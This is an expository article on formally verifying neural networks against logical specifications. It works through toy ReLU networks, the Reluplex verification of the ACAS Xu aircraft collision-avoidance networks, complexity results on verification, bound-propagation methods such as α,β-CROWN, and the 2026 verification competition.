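# Formal verification of neural networks against logical specifications in neuro-symbolic safety assurance

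## What it means to prove something about a neural network

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Engineers have long applied it to processor designs, compilers and operating-system kernels. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) traces the idea to a 1949 paper in which Alan Turing proved that a small program always stops and computes the factorial of its input. A year earlier, Turing had described machines that learn, a simple forerunner of today's neural networks. The two lines of work developed almost separately until 2010, when Pulina and Tacchella published what Albarghouthi believes to be the first method for translating a neural network into logical constraints for verification.

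Neural networks are now used in vehicle controllers, avionics and medical diagnosis, usually as one part of a larger system of ordinary software. Safety assurance for such a system means giving good reasons to believe that the whole system will not cause harm. A proof about the network can be one of those reasons, and how much it contributes depends on exactly what it covers.

### A network as a function

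A trained neural network is a function from lists of numbers to lists of numbers. It consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers called weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through an activation function. The most important activation function here is ReLU, max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. One of Albarghouthi's examples computes max(0, 2x + 1), which returns 7 for x = 3 and 0 for x = −2. A ReLU network is piecewise linear: its input space divides into regions, and within each region the output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.

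Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives a network with two inputs and three ReLU neurons that anyone can check by hand:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂), h₃ = max(0, −x₂)

y = h₁ + h₂ − h₃

The output y is always the larger of the two inputs. For (3, 5) the neurons hold 0, 5 and 0, and y = 5. For (−4, −1) they hold 0, 0 and 1, and y = −1.

Training does not produce weights as tidy as these. Bollig's next network has the same shape and less readable numbers:

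h₁ = max(0, 0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂)

h₂ = max(0, −0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂)

h₃ = max(0, 1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂)

y = 0.24h₁ + 0.84h₂ + 0.97h₃ + 0.07

The network returns 3.049 for (3, 2) and 9.026 for (4, 9), so it appears to approximate the maximum of its two inputs. Verification is meant to determine whether it stays close to the maximum for every input.

### Writing the claim down

A specification is a property in logic with two parts, a condition on the inputs (the precondition) and a condition on the outputs (the postcondition). The network meets the specification if every input that satisfies the precondition gives an output that satisfies the postcondition. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write the general form as

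∀x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x))

where f is the network, P the precondition and Q the postcondition. For the untidy network above, a reasonable specification in words would be: if both inputs lie between 0 and 10, the output differs from the larger input by at most 0.1. In symbols:

∀x₁, x₂: (0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 10 ∧ 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 10) ⇒ |f(x₁, x₂) − max(x₁, x₂)| ≤ 0.1

This example is unusually easy because a formula for the right answer exists. Most tasks given to neural networks have no such formula. Nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show a dog, and Bollig remarks that anyone who could would probably not need the network. Specifications therefore describe narrower properties that a good network should have. For example, a loan decision should not change when only the applicant's gender changes, and a small network that replaces a large one should pick the same class on a given set of inputs.

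Researchers have studied local robustness more than any other property. A network is locally robust at a given input if small changes to that input do not change its decision. For an image x₀ that the network puts in class c and a small number ε, the precondition is ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε, which means that no pixel of x differs from the same pixel of x₀ by more than ε. This notation is slightly simplified from *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026). The postcondition is that class c still gets a higher score than every other class. Albarghouthi's example is a handwritten digit of 784 pixels, each a number from 0 to 1, with ε = 0.1.

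A proof of local robustness covers only the inputs near one image, so each new image needs its own proof. What the proof shows also depends on where the label c comes from. *Mining Verdict Boundaries* uses the label that the network itself gives to x₀, and by that definition a network that labels every image a dog is perfectly robust. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, use the correct label instead, so the same network would not count as robust on images of anything else.

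### Why testing cannot settle it

If a tester tries the approximate-maximum network on all 100 pairs of whole numbers from 1 to 10, it passes every time, with a largest error of about 0.06. But at (10, 0), the neurons' values are 3.3, 0 and 10.3, and the output is 0.792 + 9.991 + 0.07 = 10.853. The error is 0.853, more than eight times what the specification allows. The failures fill a thin wedge along one edge of the square, where x₂ is so small relative to x₁ that h₂ is zero. The wedge covers about 4% of the area, so twenty random tests would all miss it nearly half the time.

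A finer grid would have found the fault with two inputs, but this approach is impractical with 784 pixels, because even a grid that allowed each pixel only two values would contain about 10²³⁶ images. More generally, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin point out, a test checks one particular input and not the whole set. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a US National Science Foundation workshop, states that testing and simulation give no formal guarantees but are still crucial for critical systems.

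A proof deals with all the inputs at once. Narrow the precondition so that both inputs lie between 1 and 10. Then h₁ and h₂ are always positive, and only h₃ can switch between zero and a positive value, which leaves two cases. If x₁ ≤ x₂, the output minus the larger input comes to

0.07 − 0.0048x₁ − 0.0028x₂

and if x₁ > x₂ it comes to

0.07 − 0.0057x₁ − 0.0019x₂

Both expressions shrink as the inputs grow, so the difference is at most 0.0624, its value at (1, 1), and at least −0.006, its value at (10, 10). This settles the narrower specification for infinitely many inputs. But each additional ReLU can double the number of cases, so a practical verifier needs ways to avoid checking them one by one.

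### From "always holds" to "no counterexample exists"

A verifier is an automatic tool that proves that a network meets a specification, finds a counterexample or gives up. A counterexample is an allowed input on which the network breaks the specification, as (10, 0) does above. Verifiers generally do not attack the "for all" statement head-on. They turn it round and ask whether an exception exists:

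∃x: P(x) ∧ ¬Q(f(x))

If some x makes this formula true, the formula is satisfiable and x is a counterexample to the original property. If no x does, the formula is unsatisfiable and the property holds for every allowed input.

In practice, people also write specifications in this reversed form. Teams in the yearly International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) receive specification files that define what a counterexample would be (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). A file for local robustness therefore describes an input that lies within ε of the original image but that the network assigns to a different class. The files use a standard format called VNN-LIB. Cordeiro and colleagues complain that in its first version the specification's writer has to do the negation by hand, and that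 a robustness claim that takes one line of mathematics runs to a couple of thousand lines for a single small image. The network is stored in a separate file. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) defend that separation in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, arguing that it lets the verifier work on the same file that engineers deploy.

A counterexample is easier to trust than a verdict of "unsatisfiable" because anyone can check it by running the network on it. For an "unsatisfiable" verdict, the user must either trust the verifier or have it produce a proof certificate, a record of the proof steps that a small separate program can check.

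Above all, users need a verifier to be sound, meaning that it never reports a false property as proved. A complete verifier always settles the question, given enough time. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a tool that always answered "unknown" would be sound. Useful verifiers that are sound but incomplete compute bounds that the network's outputs cannot exceed. Tight enough bounds prove the property, but if the bounds are too loose, the verifier answers "unknown" even when the property is true.

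Completeness is possible in principle for ReLU networks. Bollig shows this by translating the whole network into a formula of linear real arithmetic, a logic of weighted sums and comparisons for which a decision procedure exists. However, Vorobyov and Ilyushin credit *Reluplex* (2017) with the result that verification is NP-complete. No known method solves every instance of an NP-complete problem quickly, so a complete verifier may run out of time on a hard one.

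Three kinds of program do the proving, and their names are easy to mix up:

- A satisfiability solver takes a logical formula and either finds values that make it true or reports that there are none.
- An automatic neural network verifier takes a network and a specification and looks for a proof or a counterexample without human help.
- An interactive theorem prover, such as Agda or Rocq, checks proofs that people write in it.

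The first two overlap, since *Reluplex* is a satisfiability solver for linear arithmetic with ReLU built in. Interactive provers allow a much wider range of theorems, but they cope badly with large networks. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024) reports that the largest network verified purely in an interactive prover had a few hundred neurons, while automatic tools had reached millions.

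### Three claims of growing strength

A neuro-symbolic system combines neural networks with explicit programs, rules or logical reasoning. The term has no settled formal definition, as De Smet and De Raedt point out in *Defining neurosymbolic AI* (2025) before proposing one. Their fairly strict reading requires a principled integration of neural learning with symbolic knowledge and logical reasoning. In a typical design of that sort, described in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025), a network extracts symbols from raw data and a symbolic component reasons over them. Daggitt and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any program that contains both machine-learning components and traditional code, such as insurance software that hands certain cases to a trained model. The broad sense suits safety work better, because a fault in the ordinary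 code around a network can do as much damage as a fault in a reasoning engine.

Suppose someone wants to prove something about a system that controls the heater in a tank of liquid that has two thermometers. A program divides both readings by ten, so 85 °C becomes 8.5, and passes them to the approximate-maximum network. If the network's output is above 8, the program switches the heater off.

The two-case argument above proves a claim about the network alone, that for scaled readings between 1 and 10 the output is within 0.1 of the larger reading. This claim is only about numbers and would be true even if there were no tank. It also assumes exact arithmetic, whereas computers round, and Cordeiro and colleagues warn that a proof over the real numbers may not hold for the network as it runs.

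**The network with its symbolic component.** Whenever both thermometers read between 10 and 100 °C and at least one reads above 81 °C, the program switches the heater off. This follows from the network claim if the program works as described, because the larger scaled reading is above 8.1 and the output is therefore above 8. If a programmer had typed 100 instead of 10 as the divisor, then at 90 °C the network would receive 0.9 and return roughly 1, and the heater would stay on. The network claim would still be true, but the program would be giving the network inputs that the proof did not cover.

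Cordeiro et al. and Daggitt et al. split the proof of a program's property into three lemmas. The first establishes a property of the network's raw numerical inputs and outputs. The second shows that any network with that property gives acceptable answers once its inputs are converted from human units and its outputs are converted back. The third shows that the program behaves correctly with any component that gives such answers. They call the lack of a practical way to prove the second lemma the embedding gap.

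A proof can also concern how the physical system behaves over time, for example that the liquid in a heated tank never gets hotter than 90 °C. The network's output changes the heater, the heater changes the temperature, and the temperature changes the network's next input. This is called a closed loop. The claim covers every moment of operation, so no single pair of input and output can establish it. Even if the network and the program that controls the heater both meet their specifications, the tank could still overheat, because a hot heating element might warm the liquid by another 15 degrees after the program switches it off. Cordeiro and colleagues treat closed loops as a separate problem because the proof must include continuous quantities and the differential equations that govern them.

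Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that a verified property of a model gives practical assurance only when someone connects it to the requirements of the surrounding system and to assumptions about the environment. For the tank, those assumptions would have to include the thermometers' accuracy, how often the program runs, how much heat the element stores and the liquid's starting temperature.

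## Collision-avoidance networks for aircraft (ACAS Xu)

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It tracks a nearby aircraft (the intruder) and advises its own aircraft (the ownship) whether to turn. In the 2010s, researchers at Stanford and MIT Lincoln Laboratory trained small neural networks to give this advice, and developers of verifiers still test their tools on those networks.

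### From a lookup table to 45 networks

Nobody wrote the turning rules of ACAS Xu by hand. Its designers modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to new situations with known probabilities, and computed a score for every action in every situation. The scores fill a large table. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, list the seven quantities that define a situation:

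- ρ, the distance to the intruder in feet
- θ, the direction of the intruder as seen from the ownship, in radians
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's, in radians
- v_own and v_int, the two speeds in feet per second
- τ, the number of seconds until the aircraft lose their vertical separation
- the previous advisory

The five advisories are "clear of conflict" (COC), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. COC means that no turn is needed. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second.

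A grid over the seven quantities has 120 million points, with five scores at each. The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, even after engineers thinned it from an original 180 times larger. Julian and colleagues wanted to get this under 120 megabytes, because older aircraft computers have little memory and certifying new ones is slow and expensive. They tried a neural network, which needed 2.4 megabytes, and decision trees, which even with 100 megabytes gave a different advisory from the table in over 6% of situations.

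The best and second-best scores in the table are often close, so a small numerical error in the network's output can change the advice. When trained with the usual criterion, mean squared error, the network reproduced only 72–74% of the table's turning advisories. Penalising errors more heavily when they pushed the scores towards a different choice raised this to 90–94%. In simulated encounters, the network did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency, but its advice still differed from the table's in places.

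A single large network was slow to evaluate, so the engineers trained 45 small ones, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of τ. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs, has 300 ReLU neurons across six hidden layers, and outputs a score for each of the five advisories. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score. Together the networks need less than 3 megabytes, according to *Reluplex*, the 2017 paper by Katz, Barrett, Dill, Julian and Kochenderfer that set out to verify them. Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but such tests can't prove that a property holds for every possible input.

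The networks are best regarded as a prototype. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) still describes the decision logic as a set of large tables, and proposes shrinking them with binary decision diagrams instead of neural networks.

### What the networks had to satisfy

The Stanford team wrote ten properties. Three of them show the range. Below, s with a subscript is the score of an advisory.

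**Property 1.** If the intruder is distant and much slower than the ownship, the score for clear of conflict is at most 1500:

ρ ≥ 55947.691 ∧ v_own ≥ 1145 ∧ v_int ≤ 60 ⇒ s_COC ≤ 1500

**Property 3.** If the intruder is directly ahead and coming towards the ownship, the network does not advise clear of conflict:

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800 ∧ −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06 ∧ ψ ≥ 3.10 ∧ v_own ≥ 980 ∧ v_int ≥ 960 ⇒ s_COC > min(s_weak left, s_weak right, s_strong left, s_strong right)

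**Property 8.** If vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was weak left, the network advises either clear of conflict or weak left again. The team checked this on one network, for intruders behind the ownship and flying in nearly the same direction:

0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60760 ∧ −3.141592 ≤ θ ≤ −0.75 · 3.141592 ∧ −0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1 ∧ 600 ≤ v_own ≤ 1200 ∧ 600 ≤ v_int ≤ 1200 ⇒ s_COC or s_weak left is the lowest score

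In property 3, two aircraft approach head-on at 980 and 960 feet per second, so they close a gap of 1800 feet in less than a second. Even if the ownship began a strong turn at once, it would move only about 20 feet sideways in that time. The property is a sensible check on the network, since "clear of conflict" would be absurd in this situation, but proving it does not show that the aircraft miss each other, which would require a model of how both of them move.

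### Reluplex: repair first, split later

Reluplex searches for a counterexample, which for property 3 is an input in the stated range for which s_COC is no higher than any of the other four scores. These conditions and the weighted sums inside the network are all linear, so the ReLUs are the only nonlinear part of the problem.

The simplex method is a standard algorithm for the linear part. It keeps a trial value for every variable. When a value lies outside its permitted range, the method moves it back and adjusts other variables so that the equations still hold. It stops when every value is in range, or when no permitted adjustment can bring an out-of-range value back, which means the equations and ranges have no solution.

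Checking every combination of active ReLUs (which pass their input on) and inactive ones (which return zero) would require solving up to 2³⁰⁰ linear problems (about 2 × 10⁹⁰). Reluplex avoids most of them by treating each ReLU as two variables, its value b before the activation and its value f after it. The algorithm allows the variables to violate f = max(0, b) temporarily, then corrects them much as it corrects a variable that is out of range.

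The paper illustrates this with a network of one input x, two ReLUs and one output y:

b₁ = x, b₂ = −x, f₁ = max(0, b₁), f₂ = max(0, b₂), y = f₁ + f₂

Suppose the question is whether some x between 0 and 1 gives a y between 0.5 and 1. Reluplex sets everything to zero and goes on from there:

| Step | x | b₁ | f₁ | b₂ | f₂ | y | What is still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
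| Raise y, and f₁ with it | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | f₁ should be max(0, b₁) |
| Raise b₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b₁ should equal x |
| Raise x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b₂ should equal −x |
| Lower b₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | nothing |

The answer is x = 0.5, and the algorithm never had to consider cases.

If the question is instead whether any x between −1 and 1 gives a y of at least 1.5, the answer is no, because this network computes the absolute value of x. Repair alone cannot establish this. Without the ReLU conditions, the remaining equations have a solution (x = 0, f₁ = f₂ = 0.75), so the simplex method finds no contradiction and the repairs repeat in an endless cycle. Reluplex therefore splits the problem into two cases. If the first ReLU is active, x is at least 0, so b₂ is at most 0 and f₂ must be 0. Then y = x, which is at most 1. If the first ReLU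 is inactive, x is at most 0, f₁ is 0 and y = −x, which is again at most 1. Both cases contradict y ≥ 1.5, so no counterexample exists.

In this example, splitting on one ReLU also decided the other. On the aircraft networks, splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to decide all the rest, because the implementation used the known ranges of some variables to narrow the ranges of others. It split on a ReLU only after repairing it five times. When it found a contradiction, it worked out which earlier split was responsible and could undo several splits at once.

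### Ten days of computing

The Stanford team first compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple verification problems for two of the networks, with a limit of four hours per problem. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each. The commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three. Of the four logic solvers, two solved two problems each and two solved none.

The ten properties took much longer. The times below, converted from seconds, cover only the cases that Reluplex settled.

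| Property | In words | Outcome | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: COC score at most 1500 | Proved for 41 networks, 4 timeouts | 109.6 |
| 2 | Same situation: COC never has the worst score | Counterexamples for 35 networks, proved for 1 | 23.0 |
| 3 | Intruder ahead and approaching: not COC | Proved for 42 networks | 7.8 |
| 4 | Intruder ahead, flying away more slowly: not COC | Proved for 42 networks | 3.5 |
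| 5 | Near intruder from the left: strong right | Proved for 1 network | 5.4 |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: COC | Proved for 1 network | 50.1 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | Timeout | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after weak left: COC or weak left | Counterexample | 11.1 |
| 9 | Near intruder after weak right: strong left | Proved for 1 network | 27.7 |
| 10 | Far-away intruder, another network: COC | Proved for 1 network | 5.5 |

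The 166 settled cases took about ten days in total. The team also tested local robustness around five input points. At one point, Reluplex found that changing each input value by at most 0.05 could alter the network's advice, and proved that changes of up to 0.025 could not.

The two properties that failed did so for different reasons, which a verifier cannot distinguish. The counterexample to property 8 exposed a real disagreement with the original table, which simulations had also shown, and the team planned to retrain the network. For property 2, the developers examined the 35 failures and judged the behaviour acceptable, so in effect the specification was wrong. The networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advisory, so after advising a turn they may keep advising one even when the intruder is far away.

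Rounding errors could also affect the results reported as proved, because Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic. Exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. The program measured the accumulated rounding error every 5000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error passed one millionth, but *Reluplex* states that this does not guarantee soundness.

The networks and properties are still a benchmark in VNN-COMP. The 2026 competition has 186 instances of them, each a single property on a single network, with a limit of 116 seconds per instance. Together these limits total just under six hours, the maximum for a benchmark under the rules reported by Ladner and colleagues. In 2017, the settled cases of property 1 took an average of 2.7 hours each, more than 80 times the present limit. This ratio is only a rough sign of how expectations have changed, because the hardware is different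 and some tools may not solve every instance within the limit.

Marabou, whose development Katz led, succeeded Reluplex and kept its simplex core and delayed splitting. It accepts other piecewise linear functions, such as the maximum of several values, and can divide a query among several processors. Marabou is not among the thirteen tools in the 2026 competition, whose winner relies on bound propagation. Work on Reluplex still continues, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the method to convolutional networks, which are common in image processing.

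### Why verification is NP-complete

Even a good splitting strategy can produce an enormous number of cases, and *Reluplex* includes a proof that this difficulty is inherent in the problem. The proof treats the search for a counterexample as a yes-or-no question: given a ReLU network and linear conditions on its inputs and outputs, does any input satisfy them all?

The question is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. It is NP-complete if, in addition, a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every other problem in NP. "Fast" means in polynomial time, so the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

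The original argument for the first part used the counterexample as evidence, since one can run the network on it. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, pointed out that this argument does not rule out a counterexample that needs an enormous number of digits. They instead used a list of which ReLUs are active and which are not. Given this list, the problem becomes linear and can be solved in polynomial time. By a known theorem, a linear problem with rational coefficients that has an optimal solution also has one that can be written with a moderate number of digits, which closes the gap.

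For the second part, the proof turns a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with three literals joined by "or", where a literal is a true-or-false variable or its negation. The question is whether some choice of values makes every clause true. Write true as 1 and false as 0. Then the clause "a or b or c" becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

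If all three inputs to a clause are 0, the ReLU returns 1 and the result is 0. If one input is 1, the ReLU receives 0, and if two or three are 1, it receives a negative number. In both cases it returns 0 and the result is 1. A negated variable enters as 1 − x. The network adds up the results of its n clauses, and the output condition requires this sum to equal n. An input that meets this condition satisfies the formula.

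The trouble is that network inputs are real numbers, and fractions can cheat. Take the two clauses "x or x or x" and "not x or not x or not x", which contradict each other. For x = ½, both ReLUs receive −½, both clauses return 1, and the sum is 2 as required. The construction therefore needs a way to push every input towards 0 or 1. The paper adds two ReLUs for each variable, with a small number ε:

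g(x) = ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε)

For x between 0 and 1, g(x) equals ε at both ends, falls to 0 at a distance ε from each end, and stays at 0 in between. The published proof requires g(x) to lie between 0 and ε, which excludes no x between 0 and 1. Sälzer and Lange noted that this step was faulty and repaired it. One condition that works is g(x) ≥ ε/2, which leaves only inputs within ε/2 of 0 or 1.

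The required sum is then lowered slightly to n(1 − δ), where δ = ε/2. A true clause returns at least 1 − δ and a false one at most 3δ, so a formula with one false clause cannot reach the required sum if δ < 1/(n + 3). The network therefore has a suitable input exactly when the formula has a solution.

Translating a formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses takes only 600 ReLUs, twice as many as one of the aircraft networks has. Sälzer and Lange also proved that the problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output.

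These hardness results concern the worst case. Networks trained in practice don't resemble 3-SAT formulas, and the 42 proofs of property 3 needed only about 1,200 splits each. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) summarises *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) as showing that, unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP quickly, the worst-case hardness survives random changes to the network's parameters and so does not depend on exact weights.

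### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

An NP-complete problem has no polynomial-time method unless P equals NP, which is still an open question. NP-completeness alone does not establish how slow the best method must be, so researchers usually assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis of 1999, under which 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) time for some fixed c > 0.

The hypothesis is false. In October 2026, OpenAI and then Anthropic published algorithms that refute it. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) covered the news on their blog, *Computational Complexity*, under the heading "The Exponential Time Refutation". Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the new running time as 2 to the power of a constant times n · log log n / √(log n). This exponent grows only slightly more slowly than n, and the algorithms are far from polynomial.

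Verification had lower bounds that depended on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) studied networks with few inputs, such as those of ACAS Xu, which have five. A network with d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n neurons per hidden layer divides its input space into at most roughly n^((ℓ−1)d) linear regions, so a verifier could in principle check them all. For an ACAS Xu network, with 50 neurons in each hidden layer, this bound is 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹. They proved that, for a fixed number of layers, the exponent has to grow in proportion to d, and concluded that checking every region is essentially optimal. The proof assumed the hypothesis, and a version of the paper dated 3 September 2026 still does. The proof no longer supports the conclusion, though the conclusion may well be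 true.

Their other results still hold. Deciding whether a network ever returns a positive number is NP-hard even with a single input, if the network can be deep. It is also W[1]-hard in the number of inputs, which is strong evidence that no algorithm has a running time equal to a fixed power of the network's size multiplied by a factor that depends only on the number of inputs. This evidence depends on FPT ≠ W[1], a weaker assumption that the new algorithms do not affect.

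Other assumptions may recover most of what was lost. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (Molter, 2026) describes Szeider's proposal to assume directly that a certain problem about finding cliques (groups of mutually connected points) in a grid is hard. This assumption would restore the old bound for finding a clique of k points in a graph. It should also restore Froese and colleagues' bound for verification, since they start from a variant of that problem and use a number of inputs proportional to k.

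Brunner and colleagues give a rule for extending the Satisfiability Hypothesis, an assumption from 1990, to other problems. Applied to the clause construction above, the rule excludes any verifier that always runs within time 2^(r^0.99) on r ReLUs, up to a factor polynomial in the problem size. The old hypothesis would have given a bound whose exponent is r itself, up to a constant factor.

None of this makes a practical verifier faster. The construction turns formulas into networks, so a faster algorithm for formulas does not directly give one for networks. Networks can also be translated into formulas, because verification is in NP, but the formula may have many more variables than the network has ReLUs, which can cancel such a slight gain. The gain also does not appear at practical sizes. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) calculates that algorithms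 of this family beat the best earlier ones on general 3-SAT only when a formula has at least about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

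## Image classifiers and the 2026 verification competition

An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, while a classifier for colour images of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 and often has millions of weights. Reluplex searches for values that fit every equation in the network, which becomes slow at this size. The leading tools start with a faster method called bound propagation, which computes limits that the output cannot exceed anywhere in the input set. They divide the problem into cases only where those limits are too loose.

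### A small proof by bounds and cases

Take two inputs, each between −1 and 1, and this network:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ + h₂

The claim is that y never exceeds 2.5.

The crudest method keeps one interval for each neuron. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 2, and y is at most 4. This bound is correct but too loose to be useful here. Since h₁ reaches 2 only when x₂ = 1 and h₂ reaches 2 only when x₂ = −1, they can't both equal 2 at once, but the intervals don't record that both neurons depend on the same x₂.

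A straight line keeps that record. For z between −2 and 2, the graph of max(0, z) never rises above the line z/2 + 1, which touches it at both ends. Replacing both neurons with their lines gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2

The x₂ terms cancel and the limit falls to 3, which is still above 2.5, so the verifier splits on the sign of x₁ + x₂. In each case h₁ is exactly linear, and only h₂ still needs a bounding line.

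| Case | Upper bound on y | Its largest value |
|---|---|---|
| No split | x₁ + 2 | 3 |
| x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 | (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 | 2 |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 | 3x₁/2 + x₂/2 + 1 | 3 |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 | 2x₁ | 2 |

The case with x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 needs no further work. The bound for the other case stays at 3 until the verifier splits that case again on the sign of x₁ − x₂. Both halves then have a bound of 2, which proves the claim. This method, called branch and bound, splits an undecided question into cases and bounds each one until all are settled.

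### How the winning tool tightens its bounds

α,β-CROWN, a verifier whose main developers work at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, applies this method to large networks. It won VNN-COMP in both 2025 and 2026. Its name records two improvements to an algorithm from 2018 called CROWN.

CROWN first needs a range for the input z of every ReLU. If the range lies entirely on one side of zero, the ReLU is linear there and costs nothing. If it runs from a negative number l to a positive number u, the ReLU is undecided, and CROWN encloses it between two lines:

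αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The algorithm then works backwards from the output, layer by layer. To find an upper bound, it replaces each neuron with its upper line if the neuron's coefficient is positive and its lower line if the coefficient is negative, until only the network's inputs remain. It then maximizes the resulting expression by setting each input to whichever end of its range makes the expression larger.

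The lower line is valid for any slope α from 0 to 1, but the choice affects how tight the bound is. In the small network, slopes of 1 give y ≥ 2x₁, which can be as low as −2, while slopes of 0 give y ≥ 0, the true minimum. No single choice is best everywhere, so Ladner and colleagues report that the tool uses gradient ascent to adjust the slopes for the intermediate layers and the final bound together.

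**Split constraints (β).** Splitting adds a condition such as x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, which plain CROWN can use only to straighten that one ReLU. Suppose the claim had concerned y + 2x₂. In the case x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, the bound would be

x₁/2 + 3x₂/2 + 1

which reaches 3 at (1, 1). But (1, 1) violates the condition and does not belong to the case at all. Since x₁ + x₂ is never positive here, subtracting β(x₁ + x₂) for any β ≥ 0 can only raise the expression, so the result is still a valid upper bound. With β = ½ it becomes x₂ + 1, which is at most 2. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) builds such multipliers into bound propagation for every split neuron. Any non-negative values are safe, so the tool can improve them by gradient steps as well and does not need a linear-programming solver. It can also stop early and still have a valid bound.

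**Cutting planes.** The lines treat each neuron separately. A cutting plane is an extra inequality, which can involve several neurons, that always holds in the real network but not always in this approximation. In the small network, h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 1 holds for every allowed input, because for a fixed x₁ the output is largest when x₂ is 1 or −1. Adding this inequality lowers the limit to 2 without any splitting. Finding good cuts in a large network takes extra work, and one of the tool's methods infers them from the branch-and-bound search.

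Nearly all of this arithmetic is matrix operations, which graphics processors (GPUs) do quickly, so the tool can bound many cases in parallel. For smaller networks, it can also pass the problem to a solver for mixed-integer programming (linear problems in which some variables must be whole numbers). *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes the developers' description of another addition, Clip-and-Verify, which discards parts of a case that cannot contain a counterexample. The developers say it can cut the running time by more than half on one family of control problems.

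### Zonotopes and star sets

Other tools push a whole set of values forward through the network. A zonotope is a centre plus several fixed directions, each multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1. In the small network, x₁ and x₂ can serve as two of these numbers, and each undecided ReLU adds another:

h₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/2 + ½ + ½e₁, h₂ = (x₁ − x₂)/2 + ½ + ½e₂

Adding them gives y = x₁ + 1 + ½e₁ + ½e₂, which is at most 3, the same limit the straight lines gave. The tools CORA and PyRAT rely on zonotopes.

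A star set also carries linear conditions on those numbers, so when a ReLU's input changes sign within the set, the tool can split the set along that boundary without losing precision. On the small network this produces four pieces, on which y equals 2x₁, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ and 0, which gives the exact maximum of 2. The number of pieces can double with every undecided ReLU, so nnenum and NNV, which use star sets, begin with rough approximations and use the exact analysis only if those fail.

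### VNN-COMP 2026

Thirteen tools took part in the 2026 competition, up from the seven that Kaulen and colleagues list in the final ranking for 2025. The organisers ran them all on rented machines of equal cost. Ten teams chose a machine with a GPU, and three chose one with 64 virtual processors and no GPU.

A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and nothing for a timeout or "unknown". It loses 150 points for a wrong answer. Finishing faster within the time limit earns no extra points. On each benchmark, the organisers rescale the points so that the best tool gets 100, which gives a benchmark of 12 instances the same weight as one of 1,080.

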